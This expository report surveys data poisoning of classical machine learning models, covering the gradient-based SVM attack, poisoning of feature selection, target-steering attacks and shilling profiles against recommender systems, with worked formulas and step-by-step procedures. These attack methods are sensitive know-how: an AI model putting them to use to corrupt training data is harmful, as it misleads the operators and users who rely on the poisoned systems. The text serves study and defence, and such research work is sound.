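# Data poisoning of classical machine learning models: recommender systems, multi-task learning and autoregressive forecasting

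## What data poisoning is and how attacks are described

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine learning system through its training data. The attacker adds or alters examples so that the resulting model behaves as the attacker wants. For example, a film distributor could poison a film site's data by opening several hundred accounts and submitting ratings chosen to raise one title in everyone's recommendations.

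The attack is possible because a model's parameters depend on the data it is trained on. A learning algorithm takes in training data, such as past emails marked as spam or legitimate, and searches for the numbers, called learned parameters, that make a model fit those data best. In a simple spam filter, the parameters are one score for each word. If D is the training data and A is the algorithm, honest training produces the parameters θ = A(D). An attacker who adds a set of examples P makes the victim compute A(D ∪ P) instead. The algorithm still works as designed, but the attack violates an assumption behind most learning methods, that training data come from a natural or at least well-behaved source. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, gave the failure of this assumption as the main motive for their attack on the support vector machine,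 a classifier that draws a boundary between two classes of examples.

### The models and the dates

Classical models are models other than neural networks, such as support vector machines and linear regression. This report focuses on recommender systems, multi-task learning and autoregressive forecasting, which may be less familiar.

A recommender uses the ratings that users have given to predict how each user would rate the items they have not rated. It then shows each user the items with the highest predicted ratings.

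A multi-task learner trains several related models together, one for each task, so that each task's data helps shape the other models. For example, a mail provider might treat each customer's spam filter as a separate task, so that a customer who has marked few messages benefits from the messages that similar customers have marked.

An autoregressive forecaster predicts the next value of a series, such as tomorrow's gas price, from the last few values, each multiplied by a fixed weight. To predict further ahead, it uses its own forecasts as if they were observations and repeats the step.

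"Classical" describes the type of model, not the period. The main attacks on these three systems date from 2016 to 2019, when deep learning was already well established. The recommender attack in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Factorization-Based Collaborative Filtering* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2016) came four years after the support vector machine paper, and the multi-task attack in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Multi-Task Relationship Learning* (Zhao, An and colleagues, 2018) came two years later. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2018) traces research on attacks against machine learning to work on spam filters in 2004. It corrects the many neural network papers that date the field to 2014, when researchers drew wide attention to the fact that imperceptible changes to an image can fool a deep network. Attacks on classical models and attacks on deep networks therefore developed in parallel for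 several years.

### Attacks on training and attacks on a finished model

A deployment-time attack leaves the parameters θ alone and changes the input that the model receives, as when a spammer misspells telltale words to get past a filter. To poison the filter, the spammer would instead tamper with the data it trains on. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, give an example with the sales pitch "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" The spammer first sends a harmless message built from the same words, "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" A filter that only counts words treats the two messages identically, so if it trains on the harmless one as legitimate mail, the pitch is more likely to get through later. The attack fails if the filter does not retrain before the spam campaign begins, or if the pitch contains words so typical of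 spam that a few harmless messages cannot make them look legitimate.

Despite its title, *Data Poisoning Attacks against Autoregressive Models* (Alfeld, Zhu and Barford, 2016) describes a deployment-time attack rather than the poisoning of training data. The attacker knows the forecaster's fixed model and falsifies the recent values fed into it, which changes the forecasts but not the weights. Alfeld, Zhu and Barford compare this to a spammer rewording a message to get past an existing filter. In *Attacking Data Transforming Learners at Training Time*, Alfeld, Vartanian and colleagues (2019) explicitly called the earlier work a deployment-time attack and contrasted it with their own training-time attack. Li and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues nonetheless both list the 2016 paper among poisoning attacks.

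### What the attacker wants

Most of the vocabulary goes back to a group at Berkeley. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, took as their running example a system that watches network traffic for intrusions, and they sorted attacks on it along three axes:

- **Influence.** A causative attack alters training through the training data. An exploratory attack leaves training alone and probes the finished model or exploits its errors.
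- **Security violation.** Under an integrity attack, intrusions pass as normal traffic. Under an availability attack, the system makes so many errors of every sort that it becomes unusable.
- **Specificity.** This runs from targeted attacks on one input to indiscriminate attacks on a broad class of inputs.

The 2010 paper kept the eight-class scheme and tied availability more closely to false alarms, such as legitimate mail sent to the spam folder. Researchers now usually call causative attacks "poisoning" and exploratory ones "evasion", as Biggio and Roli note.

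These definitions suit a classifier that labels inputs as harmful or harmless. The 2010 paper left numerical outputs for future work, and a predicted rating, such as 3.7 stars, cannot be classed as a false alarm. Li and colleagues therefore redefined the terms for recommenders. Their availability attack maximises the total squared change in predicted ratings across all user-item pairs for which the site has no rating. Their integrity attack raises or lowers the predicted ratings of items the attacker picks. They also allow a mixture, in which the attacker promotes one item but is penalised for changing the predictions for others, because sudden odd behaviour across the whole recommender could prompt an inspection.

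The redefinition changed how some attacks are classified. Under the Berkeley scheme, training a mail filter to block orders sent to a business competitor is a targeted availability attack, because legitimate mail goes missing. In the later usage, an availability attack makes predictions worse in general, while an integrity attack changes particular predictions in any direction, so the same attack is an integrity attack. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, a survey by Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), uses the terms in the later sense. It also classifies backdoors, which are planted behaviours that appear only when an input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker, as integrity attacks. Some attacks don't fit neatly into either category. For example, in the multi-task setting, the attacker raises the overall error on a chosen group of tasks and is indifferent to the rest.

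### What the attacker may change, and how much

A common assumption is that attackers add new points, because outsiders can rarely edit a company's database but can often contribute to it. Biggio and colleagues mention the web repositories and decoy computers that collect malware samples for training, to which anyone with malware can submit it. Other attackers alter the labels of existing examples, for instance by marking spam as legitimate, or alter the features, which are the measurements that describe each example. An attacker who controls one may not control the other. If the victim labels the data carefully by hand, for example, an attacker can submit a message but not choose its label.

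Actual attacks combine these powers. In the multi-task attack, the attacker injects new points, fixes their labels in advance and optimises only their features. In a time series, the same value can be both a label and a feature. Suppose a model predicts each quarter's profit from the profits of the previous two quarters. Alfeld and colleagues point out that changing one quarter's figure then changes three training examples, because the figure is the label in one and a feature in the other two.

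The budget limits how much the attacker can alter the training data. Without a limit, an attacker could write all the data and teach the model nearly anything. The simplest budget is a share of the training set. Kearns and Li proved in 1993 that, in general, a learner cannot guarantee an error rate of at most ε once an attacker controls a fraction ε/(1 + ε) of the examples. For a target of 5% error, that is about 4.8% of the data. The theorem only rules out a guarantee, so a particular learner may do much better on ordinary data.

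The 2006 Berkeley paper worked out the price of an attack exactly for one very simple learner. The learner accepts as normal every point within a distance R of the mean of its training data, and it retrains on whatever it accepts. The attacker wants to drag this ball over some point that now lies outside. The best way is to place each new point on the edge of the ball, in the direction of the target. If the training set already holds n points, one more at distance R moves the mean by R/(n + 1). Starting from N honest points, M such additions move it by roughly R ln(1 + M/N). A shift of d radii therefore costs at least N(e^d − 1) poisoned points:

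| Shift of the ball | Poisoned points needed per honest point |
|---|---|
| half a radius | 0.65 |
| one radius | 1.72 |
| two radii | 6.39 |

The number of points the attacker needs grows exponentially because each added point becomes part of the data that the next one has to shift. These figures are optimistic for the attacker, since the calculation assumes that no new honest data arrive during the attack.

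Later papers chose budgets to suit the system under attack. Li and colleagues limit the number of fake users to a share of the real ones, and also cap the number of items each fake user may rate and the size of each rating. On a site with 10,000 users, a 3% budget would allow 300 fake accounts. An attacker who falsifies a time series adds no points, so the budget caps the size of the changes instead. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) likewise treats the limits on an attacker as dependent on the application. Percentages from different papers are therefore rarely directly comparable, because 3% of a site's users and 3% of a training set's points are different resources and are not equally hard for an attacker to obtain.

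### What the attacker knows

Biggio and Roli divide the attacker's knowledge into four parts: the training data, the features, the learning algorithm with the objective it minimises, and the trained parameters. A white-box attacker knows all four. Knowing the algorithm, its settings and the training data is enough for poisoning, because the attacker can compute the parameters from them.

An attacker without the training data can collect similar data elsewhere and train a surrogate model on them. The attacker then computes poison against the surrogate and hopes that it transfers, meaning that it also works against the victim's model. If the algorithm is also secret, the attacker has to guess it. Attackers who can only send queries and read the answers are usually described as knowing nothing. Biggio and Roli object to this description, since anyone who attacks a classifier of animal pictures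 knows at least that it was trained on pictures of animals.

The poisoning papers described above on support vector machines, recommenders, multi-task learners and autoregressive learners all begin with a white-box or nearly white-box attacker. This is partly because the attacker must predict how the victim's training will respond to the poison in order to find the best one. The attack is therefore a bilevel program, in which one optimisation problem (the victim's training) is a constraint inside another, and the attacker can't write down the inner problem without knowing the algorithm and the data.

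The papers justify assuming a fully informed attacker by citing Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should remain secure even when the enemy knows how it works. Li and colleagues concede that complete knowledge "seems extreme" but argue that a defender who relies on secrecy will underestimate the danger, since an insider can reveal the algorithm and its settings. Zhao and colleagues add that outsiders can learn about a model by querying it.

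The principle applies better to the algorithm than to the data. In cryptography it exempts the key, which stays secret, and a company's training set is more like a key than a design. The 2006 Berkeley paper assumed only that the algorithm was common knowledge, although it expressed doubt that hiding the training set would help the defender much. Biggio and colleagues called knowledge of the training data "generally, an unrealistic assumption" but kept the assumption because it gives a worst-case analysis. That is a reasonable choice for a defender who wants to know what could go wrong, and the 2010 Berkeley paper made the same choice because security researchers prefer to overestimate an attacker.

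### What white-box results leave unproved

A white-box experiment shows that an attacker with a given budget can do a certain amount of harm, but it may not show the worst case. Biggio and Roli describe such results as empirical upper bounds on the damage. This is fair when the comparison is with attackers who know less and the white-box attacker has found the best poison. But the search for poison usually stops at a local maximum, as Biggio and colleagues say of their own method, so it may miss a stronger poison. A model that withstands the computed attack may therefore still fail against another.

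White-box results also don't show how much of the harm depends on the attacker's knowledge. Older spam experiments are useful here because their attackers knew so little. The 2010 Berkeley paper reports attacks on SpamBayes, a filter that learns a spam score for every word. In the crudest one, the attacker sends emails containing an entire English dictionary. The filter trains on them as spam and raises the spam scores of ordinary words. Against a training set of 10,000 messages, relatively few such emails pushed the share of legitimate mail classified as spam to 10%, enough to make the filter unusable. A list of 90,000 words common in online discussion groups did considerably more damage because it included the slang and misspellings that people use. In a third attack, on 200 individual messages, the attacker had a one-half chance of guessing each word of the target message, and the effect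 was comparable to that of the 90,000-word list. Partial knowledge was therefore enough to do serious damage to this filter, but whether the same holds for a recommender or a forecaster has to be tested case by case.

The mathematics assumes the poison is already in the training set, but a real attacker has to get it there and keep it there. The 2010 paper identifies this as the main obstacle to poisoning a spam filter, though not a difficult one when the filter trains on all incoming mail.

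Real attackers have poisoned training data. *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models* (2020) cites attacks on Gmail's spam filter and on Tay, a Microsoft chatbot, and calls them unsophisticated. These cases are good evidence that outsiders can reach the training data of large companies, but not evidence about optimised poison, which the attackers evidently did not need.

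## Support vector machines: the first poison found by following a gradient

Before 2012, researchers mostly designed poison by hand, as with the dictionary emails sent to SpamBayes. Biggio and Roli list other examples from 2006 to 2010, such as junk network traffic that corrupted a detector of unusual activity. In these cases, the learner's rule was fairly simple, so someone could work out what kind of example would mislead it. That is much harder for a support vector machine, because a new example can shift the boundary and change how much the other examples matter. In 2012, Biggio and colleagues used calculus to find the poison. Their attacker starts with an ordinary mislabelled example, computes which small change to it would do the most harm after retraining, makes the change, and repeats.

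### The bilevel program

Let L(D ∪ P, θ) be the quantity that training minimises, usually the total error on the honest data D and the poison P plus a penalty on large parameters. Let V(θ) be the harm the attacker wants, such as the model's error on a validation set, a batch of clean examples kept out of training. The attacker's bilevel program is then:

maximise V(θ\*) over all permitted P, where θ\* is the θ that minimises L(D ∪ P, θ).

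The attacker's problem is hard because P does not appear in V. Poison affects the harm only through the trained parameters θ\*, and most learners have no formula that gives θ\* from the data. The attacker could retrain on each candidate in turn, but even a small greyscale image has hundreds of pixels to choose, which makes too many candidates to try. *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners* (Mei and Zhu, 2015) points out that bilevel problems are NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm solves all of them efficiently. Even when the victim's problem is convex, meaning that every local minimum is also a global one, the attacker's problem usually has several separate peaks.

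Attackers therefore settle for a local maximum. To approach one by gradient ascent, they replace the victim's optimization problem with the condition that the gradient of L with respect to θ is zero, which holds at the problem's solution.

### The implicit gradient

Suppose the attacker adds one point x and keeps its label fixed. Training ends where ∇θL(θ\*, x) = 0. If x moves slightly, θ\* must move too, so that the gradient stays at zero. Differentiating the condition with respect to x gives:

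H · dθ\*/dx + M = 0, and therefore dθ\*/dx = −H⁻¹M.

H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of L with respect to the parameters. M is the mixed derivative, the rate at which ∇θL changes when x moves and the parameters stay still. Roughly, M is the push that the moving point gives to the parameters, and H is the resistance they meet. The result is the implicit gradient, so called because it comes from a condition on θ\* and not from a formula for it. The chain rule then gives the direction in which the harm rises fastest:

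∇xV = −Mᵀ H⁻¹ ∇θV.

This derivation requires ∇θL to be continuously differentiable in both the parameters and the data, and H to be invertible. H is not invertible when, for example, two features are always equal, because a linear model can then shift weight from one to the other without changing its errors. Adding a penalty on squared weights fixes this. The optimum should also be unique, because the implicit function theorem, which justifies the calculation, describes only how the current optimum moves. If L has several minima, retraining may end in a different one, and the derivative does not show when this will happen.

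The attacker can avoid inverting H, which would take time proportional to the cube of the number of parameters. The usual method, described in *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2023), is to solve the linear system Hv = ∇θV for v and then compute −Mᵀv. Since v is the same for every poison point, one solution is enough for all of them, but the attacker still has to retrain the model after each move. The attacks on matrix factorisation and multi-task learning apply the same derivative to other training conditions. Neural networks usually require an approximation, because training them to an exact optimum at every step takes too much computation.

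### A worked example

The least-squares slope w of a line y = wx is the sum of the products xy divided by the sum of the squares x². For the points (1, 1) and (2, 2), the slope is (1 + 4)/(1 + 4) = 1. Adding a poison point at x = 1 with the label −1 lowers it to (1 + 4 − 1)/(1 + 4 + 1) ≈ 0.667.

Here L is half the sum of squared errors. Its derivative with respect to w is the sum of x(wx − y) over the three points, so the second derivative H is the sum of x², which is 6. Only the poison's term, x(wx + 1), depends on the poison's position, and its derivative with respect to that position is M = 2wx + 1 = 2.333. The implicit gradient is therefore −2.333/6 = −0.389, so moving the poison to the right lowers the slope further.

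We can check this gradient directly because the slope has a simple formula. With the poison at x, the slope is w = (5 − x)/(5 + x²), and its derivative at x = 1 is −14/36, again −0.389. If the attacker moves the poison to x = 1.5, the slope predicted from the gradient is 0.472, and the true slope is 0.483. The prediction is slightly off because the gradient changes along the way, so attackers take short steps and recompute it.

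Repeating the step gives projected gradient ascent. Each round replaces x with Π(x + t∇xV), where t is the step size and Π returns any point that has left the permitted region to the nearest permitted place. Suppose the poison must stay between −3 and 3, and the attacker wants to maximise the squared error on the two honest points. With small steps, the result depends on the starting position:

| Poison starts at | Ascent ends at | Final slope |
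|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 (edge of the region) | 0.143 |
| −2 | −3 (edge of the region) | 0.571 |
| −0.3 | −0.477 | 1.048 |

The attacker who starts at −0.3 ends on a tiny peak, where the poison changes the slope by less than 5%. The ascent stops there because every nearby position does less harm, even though x = 3 would do far more. Restarting from several positions reduces this risk but cannot rule it out.

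### The attack on the support vector machine

A linear support vector machine classifies a point x by the sign of f(x) = w·x + b, where the two classes have the labels +1 and −1. Training seeks a boundary with a wide margin, a strip on either side containing as few training points as possible, by minimising ½‖w‖² + C Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢf(xᵢ)). Each term in the sum is a hinge loss, which is zero for a point on the correct side and outside the margin, and grows linearly as the point moves from the margin's edge towards the wrong side. The constant C sets how heavily these losses are weighted.

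At the optimum, w = Σ αᵢyᵢxᵢ, where each αᵢ lies between 0 and C and measures how hard training point i pulls on the boundary. The Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions, which extend "the gradient is zero" to problems with constraints, divide the training points into three sets:

- Reserve points lie outside the margin on the correct side. They have α = 0 and no influence.
- Margin support vectors lie exactly on the edge of the margin, with yf(x) = 1 and α between 0 and C.
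- Error vectors lie inside the margin or on the wrong side, and have α = C.

The hinge loss has a kink at yf(x) = 1, so the smoothness condition fails. Biggio and colleagues got round this by holding the three sets fixed during each step. The reserve points then stay at 0 and the error vectors at C. Only b and the α values of the margin support vectors can respond to the poison, and they must respond in a way that keeps yf(x) = 1 for every point on the margin and Σ αᵢyᵢ = 0 overall. Differentiating these two requirements gives a linear system:

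Qss dαs + ys db = −αc dQsc, with ysᵀ dαs = 0.

Here s stands for the margin support vectors, c for the poison point, and Qij = yᵢyⱼ(xᵢ·xⱼ). The system serves the same purpose as H and M in the smooth case.

The three sets must stay fixed because the system has no unknown for a point outside the margin set. If a long step brings a reserve point onto the margin, that point starts to affect the boundary, and the computed response is wrong from then on. The attack therefore takes many tiny, equal steps. It can still stall if the poison moves to where the model fits its false label comfortably. The poison then becomes a reserve point, and αc, a factor in the gradient, drops to zero, so the gradient vanishes.

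The full procedure is short:

1. Train the machine on the clean data.
2. Copy a random example of the class under attack and flip its label.
3. Retrain with the copy included, updating the previous solution instead of starting afresh.
4. Compute the gradient of the total hinge loss on the validation set, and move the copy a small fixed distance along it.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the loss barely rises.

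The attacker maximizes the hinge loss rather than the number of errors, which changes in jumps and has no useful gradient. With a linear SVM, the loss can keep growing as the poison moves away from the data, so the attack needs a limit on where the poison can go. In a test on two clusters of points in the plane, gradient ascent moved the poison straight to the corner of the permitted square.

The same method works for machines with curved boundaries. These use a kernel, a function that replaces the dot product xᵢ·xⱼ and in effect compares the points in a transformed space. Some earlier attacks on kernel machines could place poison only in that transformed space, and an attacker has no practical way to turn such a point back into an image or an email. With this method, the attacker moves the original input directly and needs only the derivative of the kernel.

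### One poisoned digit

The main experiments used MNIST, a collection of 28 × 28 pixel images of handwritten digits. Biggio and colleagues trained linear support vector machines with C = 1 to tell 7 from 1, 9 from 8, and 4 from 0. Each training set had 100 images and each validation set 500, with about 2,000 test images per digit. In the runs shown as examples, a single poisoned image raised the error from 2–5% to 15–20%. The gradient ascent began from an image that was already mislabelled, and the error rose considerably from there, so the false label alone did much less damage. The final images look like blends of the two digits. A 7 labelled as a 1 lost the slant of its lower stroke, and a 4 labelled as a 0 gained a ring of noise.

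These figures, for one image in about a hundred, are not typical. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2014) explained in *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* that each example was the best of five restarts. When they averaged over random training sets and did not restart, the attacker needed 4–6% of the training data to reach the same 15–20% error. The results also varied widely between runs, which they attributed to the small samples. An attacker who knows the training data could privately try several restarts and use the best result, so the averages probably understate what such an attacker could do, though the examples don't show by how much.

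The small training set matters more. The model had 784 weights and only 100 training images to determine them. Every training point's α also has the same upper limit, C. When two digits are easy to separate, few correctly labelled images need an α near C, so a mislabelled image whose α reaches C can affect the weights as much as many correctly labelled ones combined.

Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, criticised earlier tests for relying on heavily reduced versions of MNIST. They ran four newer attacks, each adding poison equal to 3% of the clean data. For a linear support vector machine separating the digits 1 and 7, the strongest attack raised the error by only 2.4 percentage points, from 1.2%. On Enron, a collection of legitimate emails and spam, the increase was 31.9 points, from 2.9%.

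Their explanation has two parts. First, the average 1 and the average 7 are 6.25 standard deviations apart along the direction the clean model uses to classify, while the two classes of email are only 1.18 apart. Second, the region in which the attacker may place poison is about four times as wide as the gap between the digits, but roughly a hundred times as wide as the gap between the emails. Consistent with this, Suya and colleagues proved that, for large samples, the poisoned error cannot exceed the clean model's average loss plus the poison rate times a loss that grows with the width of the permitted region. They found a correlation across seven datasets and do not claim to have shown a cause. Still, the 2012 result supports the claim that the gradient finds harmful points more strongly than the claim that one bad example in a hundred will usually ruin a support vector machine.

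*Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (2012) acknowledges further limits. The attacker must control the poison's label as well as its features. And while an image of a digit can be edited pixel by pixel, the paper leaves open how to turn a computed list of word counts into a plausible email. Ten years later, the paper won the International Conference on Machine Learning's Test of Time award. According to AIhub's *#ICML2022 Test of Time award announced* (2022), the committee considered it one of the earliest and most influential papers on poisoning.

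### Steering a model towards a chosen target

An attacker may want the victim to learn a particular model, not just a bad one. Mei and Zhu generalised the bilevel program to cover this case. Their attacker minimises the sum of a risk, which measures how far the trained model is from the one the attacker wants, and an effort, which measures how much the data have changed. The idea comes from machine teaching, which studies how a teacher who knows how a student learns can design the best lesson for a given goal. Here the attacker is the teacher and the victim's algorithm is the student. The method applies to learners with convex training problems if the attacker changes continuous quantities, so it does not cover flipped labels.

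In one experiment, the attacker wanted a support vector machine to treat alcohol as almost the only sign of a good wine. The data described 1,600 wines by 11 measurements each, and the attacker could alter any measurement but not the quality labels. Effort was proportional to the sum of the squared changes. The computed attack reached the target weights with an effort of 370. A simpler attack, which moved each wine to the nearest point where the target model fitted it without loss, needed 515. In a second experiment, the attacker wanted a logistic regression spam filter, trained on 4,601 emails, to ignore the word "credit". The computed attack needed an effort of 232, compared with 390 for setting the frequency of that word to zero in every email. Because effort is a squared quantity, the overall size of the changes was only about 15% smaller for the wines and 23% smaller for the emails.

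These attackers could rewrite the features of the whole training set, far more access than being allowed to submit one image. The wine attack also uses a rougher gradient than the 2012 attack, because Mei and Zhu hold each α constant when its point moves and leave out how the other points readjust, which Biggio and colleagues had computed.

Their third experiment is the most instructive, because the best attack has a formula. The data are the number of days Lake Mendota in Wisconsin was frozen each year from 1900 to 2000. A least-squares line through them falls by about 0.1 days a year, a sign of warming, and the attacker wants to flatten it by changing the day counts. If effort is the sum of squared changes, the best attack tilts the whole series about its middle. For a slope of exactly −0.1, this attack subtracts five days from the count for 1900, adds five to the count for 2000, and changes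 the counts in between by less. If effort is the sum of absolute changes, the best attack alters only the final year, and by the same calculation it must add about 172 days.

Both attacks flatten the line, but anyone who plots the data will notice an extra 172 days of ice in one year. Mei and Zhu suggest that defenders compute likely attacks and have analysts inspect the examples those attacks would change. This would work well against the single large change but help much less against the tilt, where no year stands out.

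### Poisoning the choice of features

Security software often measures far more features than it needs, and feature selection keeps only the useful ones. In *Is Feature Selection Secure against Training Data Poisoning?*, Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2015) attacked three linear methods that select features while they fit a model. All three minimise squared error plus a penalty on the weights. LASSO penalises their absolute values, which sets many weights to exactly zero and drops those features. Ridge regression penalises their squares, which shrinks weights but usually removes none. The elastic net combines the two penalties.

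The attack uses the implicit gradient directly. For a poison point x with label y, the mixed derivative includes the matrix x wᵀ + (f(x) − y)I, where I is the identity matrix. With one feature and no constant term, this matrix is the number 2.333 in the worked example. LASSO's penalty has a kink at zero, where its slope could take any value between −1 and 1, and Xiao and colleagues get the right value from the optimality condition. Their attacker revisits every poison point in turn, whereas a greedy attacker would place each point only once, and uses a line search to set the length of each step.

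They tested the attack on software that detects malicious PDF files by counting 114 keywords in the file's internal structure. Each training set had 300 files and each test set had 5,000, and the results are averages over five pairs of sets. They capped each keyword count at 20, because an attacker who could add keywords without limit could influence training at will. When they added 75 poisoned files, making up 20% of the training data, LASSO's error rate rose from 2% to 20%. Ridge regression and the elastic net did slightly better. Randomly chosen files with flipped labels did much less damage.

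Feature selection broke down long before that. Xiao and colleagues compared the features selected with and without poison, using an index that equals 1 for identical choices and 0 for the overlap expected by chance. For the top 30 of 114 keywords, chance gives an overlap of about eight. With less than 5% poison, or some 15 files, LASSO's selection was already close to random. They conclude that an attacker can "almost arbitrarily control feature selection", which goes further than their evidence. They showed that an attacker can make the selection nearly random, but did not test whether the attacker can make the victim select a particular set of features.

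Ridge regression resisted the poisoning best. Xiao and colleagues suggest that this is because it spreads weight over many features, so each training point affects the ranking less. LASSO's reputation for robustness concerns random noise, whereas poison pushes consistently in one direction and has fewer features to overturn when a method relies on only a few.

They also computed poison on surrogate data, 300 other files from the same sources, and it worked about as well. This is evidence that keeping the data secret offers little protection, though the attacker still knew the features and the algorithm. The finding does not hold for every dataset. *A Separation Result Between Data-oblivious and Data-aware Poisoning Attacks* (2020) proves that some LASSO problems are safe, with high probability, from attackers who cannot see the data but highly vulnerable to those who can. In the construction,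 a few poisoned examples are enough to make LASSO select one unstable feature, but the attacker has to inspect the actual dataset to find out which one.

### Victims who retune the model

Both the 2012 attack and the attack on feature selection hold constant the strength of the penalty on large weights, which a real victim might change. The victim chooses this setting, usually written λ, before training. In the support vector machine, C plays the same role in reverse, so a small C means a relatively strong penalty. Xiao and colleagues tuned λ for good performance, then kept it the same however much poison they added. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues argue that this exaggerates the harm. A strong penalty makes the trained weights less sensitive to any single point, so a victim who notices worse results on clean data and raises λ will undo some of the harm.

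They tested the argument with a harder bilevel program, in which the victim chooses λ to minimise the error on a small trusted validation set while the attacker chooses poison to maximise the same error. In experiments on logistic regression and neural networks, the chosen λ rose with the amount of poison, which weakened the attack. A λ fixed in advance was either too low to resist poison or so high that it reduced accuracy when there was no attack. They did not repeat the digit experiment on support vector machines, so we don't know how far its figures would fall. The protection also depends on the validation examples being free of poison. If the victim tunes λ by cross-validation, which validates on each part of the training data in turn, some of the examples used to judge each λ will be poisoned.

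## Recommender systems before optimisation: fake ratings written by rule

Researchers had been attacking recommender systems since at least 2002, but no one used a gradient attack like the one on support vector machines until 2016. Before then, researchers wrote fake ratings by rule, such as "give the target film five stars and every other film roughly its average rating". They called this shilling, after the shill who poses as an ordinary customer and praises the goods.

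People were already manipulating real recommender systems. Van Roy and Yan (2009), in *Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering Systems*, cite a December 2002 CNET News story about Amazon. Someone had manipulated its recommender so that customers who viewed a spiritual guide by a well-known Christian evangelist saw a recommendation for a sex manual for gay men. The motive may not have been money in that case, but it was on the news site Digg. Resnick and Sami (2008), in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, describe a side market in paid Digg votes, which *Wired* had covered in 2007.

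### How neighbourhood methods predict a rating

Collaborative filtering is recommendation from ratings alone, without any description of the items. The early attacks were aimed at neighbourhood methods, which Amazon, Netflix and YouTube all used. The user-based version finds the people whose past ratings most resemble Alice's and averages their opinions of a film she has not rated. The usual measure of resemblance is the correlation between two users' ratings of the films they have both rated. It is 1 when the ratings rise and fall together and −1 when they move in opposite directions. The predicted rating of item i for user u is:

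p(u, i) = r̄(u) + Σ s(u, v)(r(v, i) − r̄(v)) / Σ |s(u, v)|

Here r̄ is a user's average rating, s is the similarity, and the sums run over the k most similar users v who have rated the item. Subtracting each neighbour's average adjusts for some people rating more generously than others.

| | Film A | Film B | Film C | Film D | Film E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 5 | 1 | 3 | ? | ? |
| Ben | 4 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
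| Cara | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Fake user | 4 | 2 | 3 | – | 5 |

Suppose the site bases each prediction on only the most similar user. Before the attack this is Ben, whose correlation with Alice is 0.87, while Cara's is −0.87. Ben rated D one star above his average and E one star below it. Alice's average is 3, so her predicted ratings are 4 for D and 2 for E, and the site recommends D. The fake user's correlation with Alice is exactly 1, although they gave the same rating to only one of the three items they both rated. The site therefore uses the fake user to predict Alice's rating for E. The fake user rated E 1.5 stars above their own average, so the prediction rises to 4.5. The prediction for D is still 4, so the site now recommends E.

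With larger neighbourhoods, the attacker needs more fake users. If the site averaged over everyone with a positive correlation, one fake user would raise E only to 3.3, and the attacker would need four identical fake users to push E above D.

The item-based version compares the columns of the table. Two films are similar if the people who rated both tended to rate both above, or both below, their own averages. The site predicts Alice's rating of E by averaging her ratings of the films most similar to E, weighted by similarity, and ignores films with a negative similarity. The same fake user fails against this method, and the prediction for E falls slightly, from 1.6 to 1.4.

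An attacker controls every rating in a fake user's row of the table but can only add to a film's column, which honest users have mostly filled, so the attacker has to choose the ratings differently. Suppose the attacker replaces this fake user with two others, who each give five stars to A and E and one star to B and C. E then resembles Alice's favourite film, A, but neither of the other films she has rated, so her predicted rating for E rises to 5.

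### The profiles and what they require

O'Mahony, Hurley and Silvestre began this line of research with *Promoting Recommendations* (2002), which argued that researchers should test how recommenders cope with malicious ratings as well as how accurate they are. In a 2004 paper with Kushmerick, O'Mahony and colleagues divided robustness into accuracy, meaning whether the recommendations are still good after an attack, and stability, meaning how far the predictions move. Their attacker copied the profiles of real users and added a rating for the target item. The attacks succeeded in both raising and lowering predicted ratings, but they required access to the site's database. Later researchers proposed profiles that need less:

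| Profile | Ratings of items other than the target | What the attacker must know |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Random, centred on the site's overall average | The overall average and spread |
| Average | Random, centred on each item's own average | Every item's average rating |
| Bandwagon | Highest rating for a few bestsellers, random for the rest | Which items are popular |
| Segment | Highest rating for items that a chosen group likes, lowest for the rest | What that group likes |

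To push the target, the profile gives it the highest possible rating. To "nuke" it, the profile gives it the lowest.

The average profile requires the most data, but many sites publish average ratings. The bandwagon profile requires no data from the site, since anyone can find out which books are bestsellers. A profile full of bestsellers also overlaps with those of many real users. O'Mahony, Hurley and Silvestre (2005), in *Recommender Systems*, also found that attackers with little knowledge of the ratings could still succeed.

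### Experiments on film ratings

Lam and Riedl (2004), in *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit*, compared the two neighbourhood methods on data from MovieLens, a film site run by their own research group. The data held about a million ratings of 3,404 films by 7,463 users. The attacker pushed 22 films, ranging from an unreleased title to long-standing favourites, and each fake user rated every film on the site. The table gives the average rise in the predicted ratings of the pushed films, on a scale of one to five stars:

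| Profile | Fake users | Rise, user-based | Rise, item-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 25 | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| Random | 100 | 0.83 | 0.07 |
| Average | 25 | 1.03 | 0.36 |
| Average | 100 | 1.30 | 0.47 |

A higher predicted rating helps the attacker only if people see the film listed, and half of all recommendation searches on MovieLens ended within the first 40 titles. Lam and Riedl therefore also counted how many of the 22 films appeared in a user's top 40. Adding 100 average profiles, equal to only 1.3% of the number of real users, raised the count from 0.57 to about 11.5 under the user-based method, but only from 0.24 to about 0.5 under the item-based one. Films with few ratings gained the most places in the user-based lists, so new releases are particularly exposed.

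The site's operator could easily have missed these attacks. None raised the average prediction error by more than 0.023 stars, because the damage was confined to a few films among thousands.

Lam and Riedl advised operators to prefer item-based methods. A year later, Mobasher, Burke and colleagues (2005), in *Effective Attack Models for Shilling Item-Based Collaborative Filtering Systems*, showed that how well these methods resisted attack depended on the profile the attacker chose. Their MovieLens dataset was smaller, with 943 users and 1,682 films. Average and bandwagon profiles again had much less effect on the item-based method. The segment profile was designed to attack that method, and works like the pair of fake users who made film E resemble film A.

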